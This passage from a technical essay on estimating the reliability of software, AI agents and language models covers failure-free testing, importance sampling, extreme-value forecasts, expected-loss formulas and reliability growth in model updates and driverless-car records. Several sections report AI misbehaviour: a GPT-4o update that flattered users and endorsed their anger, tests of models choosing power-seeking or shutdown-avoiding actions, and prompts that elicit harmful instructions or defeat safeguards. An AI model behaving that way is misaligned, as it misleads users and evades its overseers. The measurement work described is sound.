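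In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) object to assuming a constant failure rate. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and then fail when the counter returns to zero. A leap-day fault can stay hidden for about 35,000 hours of continuous running, from one 29 February to the next. They also note that running a million copies for an hour each is no evidence that one copy can run for two hours.

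These examples are most relevant to agents that keep notes or memory between tasks. A tester can avoid part of the problem by treating a whole session, from a fresh start to the end, as one demand, but this reduces the number of demands and doesn't help with a date that no test session included.

### Worst-case priors

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend such a detailed prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs about the failure rate, and uses whichever prior fits them and gives the least favourable answer.

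Suppose that before testing, an engineer is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. She wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst prior consistent with her belief has two parts:

- It puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000, the rate within her belief that makes a clean test least likely. The clean test then supports her belief as little as possible.
- It puts the other 10% just above one in 1,000. Her claim is then false, but the system still has the best possible chance of passing.

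Let θ be her initial confidence, ε the rate she believes in and b the rate she wants to claim. After n clean demands, the probability that her claim is true is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 830 clean demands, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. The two figures are not strictly equivalent, because the first concerns the probability that the claim is true and the second concerns how often bad systems would pass. With an initial confidence of only 50%, she would need about 3,270 demands, so a weak belief saves no testing. If she wanted to claim one in 10,000, the rate she started with, the worst-case probability would stay at 90% however long she tested.

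Another version starts from the probability that the system has no faults at all. If an engineer puts this at 50% and assumes nothing about the failure rate if there are faults, then a test with no failures implies at least an 83% chance that the system will run without failure for another period as long as the test. For a period ten times as long, the chance is at least 60%. The flat prior gives 50% and 9% for the same two periods.

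In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice is evidence for this kind of perfection, rather than for any particular failure rate above zero, because it aims to remove faults altogether. That argument can work for a short program in a reactor's shutdown system, but it is little help with a neural network, which, as Wiesbrock notes, will always make some mistakes. For a language model, an engineer would have to use the first version and find evidence for the 90%. Both versions still assume that the tests are independent.

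### What safety standards require

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted rates of dangerous failure. Daniels and Tudor reproduce an annex that gives the failure-free record needed at each level. The table shows the figures for 95% confidence, calculated by applying the rule of three to the lowest rate in each range.

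| Level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands | Failures per hour in continuous use | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

The annex is non-binding guidance for existing software. For new software, the standard mainly prescribes development and checking methods, which become stricter at higher levels. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still did not agree on what failure rate those methods achieve.

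The aviation software standard DO-178C goes further and does not allow safety assessors to derive software failure rates from its levels. Daniels and Tudor favour this approach and would rely on other evidence of safety before software enters service. Littlewood and Strigini reply that uncertainty about a system remains even when nobody calculates it, and that people should know before deployment if a calculation justifies only limited confidence.

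Standards for AI in safety functions are less specific about numbers. The international technical report TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk of class III enough. Deep learning models usually belong in class II or III. The report lists factors to consider when deciding how much test data is needed, such as the intended risk reduction and the complexity of the environment, but gives no formula.

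It also explains why ordinary software tests work poorly on neural networks. A network has training data instead of a written list of required behaviours that testers could check it against. Adding data to fix one hazard can also change how the network handles another.

Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). A draft from the British standards body BSI applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software only with the additional requirements of a new specification, TS 22440. That specification is unfinished, and its part on examples was still a committee draft in April 2026.

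TS 22440 also covers using conventional safety functions to guard AI systems, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page. For example, a neural network could plan a robot's movements while an interlock cuts the power if anyone enters the robot's cage. Engineers can feasibly test an interlock 3,000 times, and it can be simple enough for them to examine completely.

### Estimating a language model's reliability by category

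Most people use language models without an interlock, so they need a reliability estimate for the model itself. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose HIP-LLM, a method for estimating the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure, for a particular pattern of use.

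The method divides tasks into broad domains, such as coding and law, and smaller categories within them, such as Python and C++. Python results affect the estimate for C++ but not the one for law. The operational profile determines how much each category counts. Suppose a model fails on 2% of coding tasks and 10% of legal ones. Someone whose work is 90% coding and 10% legal has an average failure rate of 2.8% and a 57% chance of getting through 20 tasks without a failure. If those shares are reversed, the failure rate is 9.2% and the chance is 15%.

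HIP-LLM uses a set of priors instead of one and reports the range of resulting estimates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explain the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. If each prior carries as much weight as ten earlier flips, and the prior estimates range from 30% to 70% heads, the updated estimates range from 30% to 50%. With 300 heads in 1,000 flips, they would range only from 30.0% to 30.4%. A wide range is therefore a sign that the answer still depends on the choice of prior.

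In experiments on several benchmark datasets, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that the method gave a more nuanced picture than benchmark scores or earlier statistical methods. That picture may not be more accurate, and checking would require comparing the predicted chance of a failure-free run with records of how often people had one.

The method assumes that tasks are independent draws from the operational profile and that each runs in a new session. Categories can contain both easy and hard tasks, because a random draw from a mixed category fails at the category's average rate. But benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. If the calculation treats these as independent, its range will be too narrow, for the same reason that 30,000 variants can provide only as much evidence as 594 tests. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note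 that earlier work by Miller at Anthropic corrects for such groups, though without an operational profile.

One person's future tasks may also resemble each other more than tasks from the whole profile do. Suppose a model fails on 2% of coding tasks because one programmer in 50 uses a library that it always gets wrong. If failures were independent, every programmer would have a 67% chance of 20 clean tasks. In fact, 49 of the 50 will have 20 clean tasks, and the model will fail on every task for the other one.

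Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption does not hold for agents, because memory and tool use connect one task to the next. They say agents need a fundamentally different model.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars were as safe as human drivers. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Under the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher a rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

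Driverless taxis have since driven distances on this scale carrying paying passengers. Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had an average of 1.4 deaths over that distance and a 25% chance of none, so even a record of no deaths would not have shown that the cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so useful evidence about them takes fewer miles to gather. Waymo's own researchers compared the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with crash rates for human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. This is good evidence about serious crashes on the roads where the cars operated, but converting it into a death rate requires assuming that deaths fall in the same proportion.

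These miles also combine different versions of the software. Daniels and Tudor argue that any change to a program should restart the count unless someone can justify keeping the earlier evidence. If that rule were applied strictly, a company that updates its cars every month would need a fleet that drives more than nine million miles a day to accumulate 275 million miles on one version.

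## Estimating rare and severe failures with weights

A failure-free test counts every run equally, so demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million takes millions of runs. Testers can learn more from fewer runs if they choose risky cases more often than these occur in use, then weight each result to correct for this. This weight is easy to confuse with two others, one for how often a case occurs in use and one for how much harm a failure does.

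Suppose one in 1,000 requests to a refund agent involves a foreign currency, but half of the requests in a tester's test set do. A mistaken refund costs £400 on average if it involves a foreign currency and £20 if not.

| Weight | Foreign-currency request | Any other request | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | 0.1% | 99.9% | Operational profile |
| Sampling weight | 0.002 | 1.998 | Frequency in use divided by frequency in the test |
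| Harm | £400 | £20 | Records of losses |

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in use and q(x) its probability in the test. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

P(failure) = Σ p(x) 1{x fails} = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × 1{x fails}

where 1{x fails} is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q, so the tester can draw n inputs from q and calculate

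estimate = (1/n) Σ 1{xᵢ fails} p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

This method is called importance sampling. Suppose the refund agent fails on 50 of the 500 foreign-currency requests and on none of the other 500. Each failure has a weight of 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.01%. The unweighted rate in the test, 5%, is 500 times too high. If only foreign-currency requests fail, about 1,900 test requests are enough for a standard error of a tenth of the estimate. The same precision would take about a million requests if they were drawn as they arrive in use.

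One failure with a large weight can change the estimate a lot. If the agent had also failed on one of the other 500 requests, the weight of 1.998 would have raised the estimate from 0.01% to 0.21%. A common check divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives about 1.1, so the 51 failures would provide about as much information as 1.1 equally weighted ones. The original estimate of 0.01% is also uncertain, because 500 ordinary requests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% on such requests.

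The method also requires q to be above zero wherever the system can fail. Suppose ordinary requests fail once in 10,000, which makes the true overall rate 0.02%. A test using only foreign-currency requests would give an estimate of 0.01% however long it ran, and its error bar would keep narrowing around that figure.

Weights are more likely to be uneven when the inputs are text, because an input's weight is the product of one ratio for each token. If two failing inputs are each 30 tokens long, and every ratio is 1.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second, the first counts about 190,000 times as much as the second.

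### Accelerated tests

Hardware engineers speed up testing by running parts hotter or harder than normal, then use a physical model to convert the results to normal conditions. Pan and colleagues list equivalents for AI: heavier use, harder inputs (such as adversarial or deliberately corrupted ones) and harsher environments. No physical law converts a failure rate on corrupted inputs into one on ordinary inputs. Importance sampling can make this conversion, but only if the tester knows how likely each case is both in use and in the test. Otherwise an accelerated test finds faults without measuring how often they would cause failures in ordinary use.

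For driverless cars, records of human driving can supply the first of these probabilities. In 2016 Ding Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan simulated a car that other drivers cut in front of. They fitted distributions to recorded lane changes, made dangerous ones more common in the simulation, and weighted the resulting crashes back to their normal frequency. A thousand simulated miles exposed the car to as many challenging situations as 2 million to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. The result covers one kind of crash, and it depends on the fitted distributions being right for very dangerous cut-ins, which have the fewest records.

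### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether such estimates work on language models. They estimated how often a given token would be a model's top choice on random inputs, such as strings of random English words. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton first ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

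Two of the methods used importance sampling. The simpler one treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high score M(x) for the target:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M(x)/T)

where T controls how strongly the walk favours high scores. This version can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

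The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity without needing an input that produces the target. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the internal activity for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

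The table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale into the typical factor by which an estimate was too high or too low.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best, but errors would probably be larger in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would normally know. The adjustment also replaced estimates of zero with a positive number.

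In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the tests without this adjustment. Both importance-sampling methods often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero because they had found no input that produced those tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many simulated internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target, creates variations of them and repeats the process. If each round keeps one state in ten, eight rounds would reach events with a probability of one in 100 million. The estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. They also depend on an assumed distribution of internal states.

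The best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the three earlier ones they tested on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD beat their method because QLD tends to overestimate. Overestimating can suit someone deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, but it will also produce more false alarms.

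The failures people worry about seldom consist of a single token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers to a fixed request. The method alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version and weights them by how likely the original model was to give them. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually include no harmful answers.

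### Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to 100,000

Importance sampling needs a known probability for each case, and nobody can write down the probability of every prompt that users will send. The method that Jones, Tong and colleagues present in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) needs only a sample of prompts. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output shows some unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still have a probability of one in 1,000. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict the highest elicitation probability among many more prompts.

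The method first converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ is often close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. Setting that share to 1/n gives the level that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, so pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The paper's printed formula has the wrong sign in front of b. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample.

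Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.1%. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If this trend continues, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by 0.75 again. One prompt in 10,000 would then have a p above 0.6%, one in 100,000 above 2%, and one in a million above 5%.

The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts asking for instructions for each. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results for much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

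| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Some error is unavoidable, because even if someone knew the one-in-n level exactly, the highest of n prompts would exceed it 63% of the time.

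Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 17 percentage points on average. In another test, models chose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and the average error was 5 points.

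The extrapolation can miss a failure region just as importance sampling can. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a rare script that always defeats the model's safeguards. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the ten highest scores would not reveal the problem. Jones and colleagues also assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the sample. Their largest tests were at most 1,000 times the size of the sample, and a service that handles billions of requests is well beyond that range.

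### From failure rates to expected loss

A failure that someone catches in time may do no harm. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, separates the steps from failure to loss:

E[loss] = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × E[severity given failure and harm]

All three factors refer to one complete system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. The formula excludes misuse, as well as harm from a system that works as intended. These need their own estimates. Srivastava says none of the framework has been empirically validated, and illustrates the formula with invented numbers.

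| Version of an agent | Failure | Harm given failure | Average severity | Expected loss per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No independent check | 4% | 80% | 60 | 1.92 |
| Server checks limits | 4% | 1% | 70 | 0.028 |
| Server checks limits, agent has less authority | 3% | 0.5% | 60 | 0.009 |

The check doesn't change how often the agent fails, but it stops most failures from doing harm. Average severity rises from 60 to 70 because the harms that get past the check are larger. An engineer who adds a safeguard therefore can't reuse a severity figure measured without it.

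Estimating the factors separately can reduce the testing needed. At a failure rate of 4%, a tester would wait about 1,500 sessions for 60 natural failures, but she can force 60 failures and see whether the server stops them. Even if it stops all 60, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the chance that a failure causes harm, well above the 1% in the table. The bound applies in use only if the forced failures resemble the ones that occur there.

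The formula is exact only if each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose the refund agent fails on 10% of foreign-currency requests and on one in 10,000 others, and every failure costs money. Its overall failure rate is 0.02%, and the average possible loss across all requests is £20.38. Multiplying the two gives about £4,100 per million requests, but the true expected loss is about £42,000 because the agent fails much more often on the requests where failure is more expensive. The severity factor should therefore be the average loss among failures, £210.

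Foreign-currency requests make up 0.1% of use but account for half of the failures and 95% of this loss. A tester estimating the loss should therefore sample them even more heavily than one estimating only the failure rate.

### When a few failures cause most of the loss

Average severity may be almost impossible to measure if a few failures are far worse than the rest. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds s is (m/s)^α, where m is the smallest loss. A lower α means a heavier tail. The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The table uses a smallest loss of £1,000.

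| α | Average loss | Share from the worst 1% of failures | Share from the worst one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £1,500 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | £3,000 | 22% | 5% |
| 1.2 | £6,000 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.05 | £21,000 | 80% | 64% |

At α = 1.2, more than a fifth of the average comes from failures so rare that a record of 100 failures has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The average of such a record is usually too low, then jumps when a very large loss arrives. Fitting the distribution doesn't solve this, because with 100 failures the standard error of α is about 0.12, so an estimate of 1.2 is compatible with an average loss anywhere from about £3,300 to infinity.

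Real losses are limited because an agent can't lose more money than it can access. Capping each payment therefore lowers the average loss and makes it easier to estimate.

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) suggests that for AI systems with little failure history, analysts borrow a distribution from similar machinery. They would draw most outcomes from it but, with a small probability ε, draw from a heavy-tailed distribution instead. Experts would choose ε and the heaviness of the tail, then revise both as data arrive. The expected loss may then depend mainly on those two judgements. In the type of tail Perrier proposes, raising the shape parameter from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the average extreme loss by five.

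Perrier also describes two measures of the tail. Value at risk at 99% is the loss that 99% of cases do not exceed. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, so an estimate from 100 cases rests on only one of them. When nobody can defend a particular distribution, Srivastava recommends describing a severe but plausible scenario and asking whether the organisation could withstand it. This requires no probability, so it avoids a hidden guess about the tail, but the result can't be compared with an expected loss.

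### Agent risk as hazard, severity and reach

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the probability of default times the share lost times the amount owed. For an AI agent, the equivalent is

expected harm ≈ P(harmful action) × severity × reach

Severity falls if people can detect and reverse the action in time. Reach, which they call blast radius, is the number of accounts, records or pounds that the action can affect. If each step has a constant hazard h, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is

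P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Doubling the number of steps T less than doubles this probability if the hazard h is constant. If the probability is P over T steps, it is 1 − (1 − P)², or 2P − P², over 2T steps, which is always less than 2P. With h = 0.4%, it is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. With h = 18%, it is 91% and 99%. Nagaraj and Lee are therefore wrong to write that doubling T raises the probability "super-linearly" when h is small. It could more than double only if the hazard were higher in the second half of the run, as it may be after an uncorrected error.

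The formula can also undercount harm in long or risky runs. At h = 18%, an agent that continues after a harmful action takes an average of 2.2 such actions in 12 steps, but P cannot exceed 1. To correct this, severity would have to cover all the harm in a run instead of the harm from one action.

Nagaraj and Lee show how multiplying separate averages can underestimate expected loss. In their simulation, 3% of runs face an attack that makes harmful actions more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach. The true expected financial loss is $1,775 per run, but multiplying the averages gives only $838. This factor of 2.1 depends on numbers they chose for illustration. Calculating the loss separately for runs with and without an attack, then weighting each result by how often that case occurs, would avoid the error.

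In the same simulation, the worst 1% of runs account for roughly 94% of the expected loss, so the loss in an ordinary run is a poor guide to the average. Value at risk at 99% is about $17,000, but the average loss in the worst 1% of runs is about $166,000. Nearly all of those runs involve an attack.

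## Field failure records and whether repairs make a model more reliable

An estimate of expected loss goes out of date whenever developers repair the system. They need records of failures in use to find out whether the repairs worked. A repaired system keeps running, so its record is a series of dated failures, which statisticians call recurrent events.

They usually model them as a Poisson process with a rate λ(t) that can change over time. The expected number of failures by time t is

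μ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du

and the counts in separate periods are independent. Reliability growth is a fall in λ(t) as engineers find and repair faults.

### Counting down a stock of faults

The Goel-Okumoto model is a standard growth model for software. It starts with an expected number of faults, a, and gives each undiscovered fault the same rate, b, of causing a failure. Engineers remove each fault as soon as it causes one. The failure rate is then proportional to the number of faults left, which gives

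μ(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) and λ(t) = ab e^(−bt)

With a = 100 and b = 0.02 per hour, the rate starts at 2 failures per hour. After 100 hours, testers have found about 86 faults and the rate is 0.27 per hour. A manager who wanted at most one failure per 100 hours could plan for 265 hours of testing.

That plan assumes that faults run out, but in the Musa-Okumoto model, μ(t) = α ln(1 + βt), they never do. With α = 57.9 and β = 0.0346, this model has the same starting rate and the same number of failures in the first 100 hours as the earlier model, but a very different forecast.

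| | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the first 100 hours | 86 | 86 |
| Failures in the next 100 hours | 12 | 33 |
| Rate after 200 hours, per hour | 0.04 | 0.25 |

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions behind the Goel-Okumoto curve: the expected total number of failures is finite, engineers remove faults instantly and perfectly, and failure counts in different intervals are uncorrelated. For b to stay constant, people must also keep using the program in the same way.

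The assumption that a program has a finite number of faults is doubtful even for ordinary software. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes an infinite number, a few of which cause failures often and many of which rarely do, and argues that this makes sense when repairs can introduce new faults. Assuming an infinite number makes even more sense for a language model. People can phrase requests in endless ways, and one gap in the training data can cause failures on any number of them, so it isn't clear what would count as a single fault.

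Repairs to a language model may also be incomplete. Suppose a booking agent misreads "next Friday", and its developer adds an instruction about that phrase. The agent may still misread "Friday week", although the developer has marked the fault as fixed. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which covers forecasts of outages at machine-learning services, includes a version of the Goel-Okumoto model for imperfect repairs. After i − 1 failures, the rate is

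[K − p(i − 1)]λ

where K is the initial number of faults and λ is the failure rate per fault. The paper defines p as the probability of imperfect repair, but the formula works only if p is the probability that a repair succeeds. (With p = 0, the rate never falls.) With K = 100 and λ = 0.02 per hour, the rate after 86 failures is 0.28 per hour if every repair works and 0.62 if 80% do.

Even in this version, a repair can fail to help but can't make the system less reliable. But retraining can make an AI model worse at tasks it used to get right, because it changes weights that the model also uses for many other tasks.

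### Updates that break what used to work

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of small open models on the same questions. In the five main pairs, the newer version's average accuracy was 4 to 20 percentage points higher. Yet each newer version failed at least 8% of the HumanEval programming tasks that its predecessor had solved. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

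These figures come from one answer per question, with sampling randomness turned off. If both versions would get a question right about half the time, it could count as a regression by chance, so repeated sampling would better measure what the models lost. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest dates from April 2025.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they discuss. The old model fixed some of the new failures but failed on some requests that the new model had handled correctly.

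An update can also have opposite effects on two products built on the same model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini and changed nothing else, exact agreement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with another.

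With the first prompt, the update reportedly lost 28% of the older model's correct judgments. The accuracy figures fit this claim only if it means 28% of all judgments, which is nearly half of those the older model got right. Yet the correlation with human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, so the newer model may mostly have graded on a different scale. If so, rewriting the prompt could recover much of the loss.

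Smaller updates introduced fewer new errors. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of judgments went from right to wrong with the first prompt. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, because Yu and colleagues report that the Gemini models' overall accuracy was stable across three runs but don't report whether individual judgments were.

### When the product changes around the model

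A provider can also change a product's reliability without retraining the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in its coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
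- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. It removed this four days later, after a broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's usual tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Anyone fitting a single growth curve to failures from those weeks would have mixed data from several versions of the product.

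Changes to a model can also interact. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which may have favoured agreeable answers. The update did well in the company's tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Failure records have the same weakness, because an update that increases sycophancy will look like an improvement if nobody has defined sycophancy as a failure.

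People may also change the work they give a system. For example, if an agent gets better at both routine and complex tasks, its owner may give it more complex ones.

| | Routine tasks | Complex tasks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 9,000, of which 1% fail | 1,000, of which 10% fail | 1.9% |
| After the update | 5,000, of which 0.8% fail | 5,000, of which 8% fail | 4.4% |

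The failure rate falls by a fifth for each kind of task, but the overall rate more than doubles. Without a log that records the type of task, no one could tell that the update helped.

### Two analyses of driverless-car records

The best public record for testing reliability growth models on AI comes from self-driving cars. California used to require companies testing them to report each vehicle's monthly mileage and every disengagement, meaning each time the car left autonomous mode. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed two years of these reports, from December 2017 to November 2019. The 482 vehicles in their data, from four companies, drove about 4.3 million miles and had 479 disengagements.

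They modelled each vehicle separately. On day t, vehicle i has the rate

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance it drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the company's rate per thousand miles. A car that drives twice as far therefore has twice as many expected disengagements. They fitted three standard growth curves for λ₀, including Musa-Okumoto, and a flexible curve that can follow irregular changes.

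The rate fell at three of the companies. It fell from about 0.2 to 0.05 per thousand miles at Cruise and from about 10 to 0.1 at Pony AI. Pony AI's improvement is less certain than it looks, because all of its events in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6.

Hong, Min and colleagues describe Waymo's rate as falling from about 0.1 to 0.05. However, the parameters they report imply a rate of about 0.08 at the start, 0.09 after eight months and 0.06 at the end, so the rate improved only later in the period.

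They also tested whether some cars were more prone to disengage than others, known as frailty, and found almost no sign of it at any company. That result is plausible if a company's cars all run similar software. But the cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 events in September 2026, using monthly totals for each company. In their model, the logarithm of the rate per mile changes by a constant amount β each month. They also checked for overdispersion, which makes a trend look more certain than it is. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month. A Poisson distribution would give the monthly count a standard deviation of about 3 around the trend. The actual variance was about twice the Poisson variance, so the standard deviation was more than 4.

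They measured this with a dispersion factor φ, which is about 1 for Poisson counts, and multiplied each standard error by √φ. The intervals below use their adjusted standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | φ | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
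| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

After the adjustment, Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement. Waymo's trend was borderline before it, with a β of −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011. With the adjusted standard error of 0.016, the trend is not distinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress.

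Waymo may still have improved, since the interval for the change in the rate over the whole two years runs from a 70% fall to a 27% rise. Some of the overdispersion may also come from fitting a steady trend to a rate that rose before it fell. Pan and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as changes in routes or the fleet, which their adjustment allows for but can't identify.

### A disengagement is not a crash

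A test driver may take over because the car is about to hit something, or because she is being careful near a school. If a company tells its drivers to take over less often, these recorded takeovers, called disengagements, will fall even though the software is the same. The count also misses dangerous moments when nobody took over. Fewer disengagements per mile can therefore mean better software, less cautious drivers or easier roads, and the records do not include enough detail to tell these causes apart.

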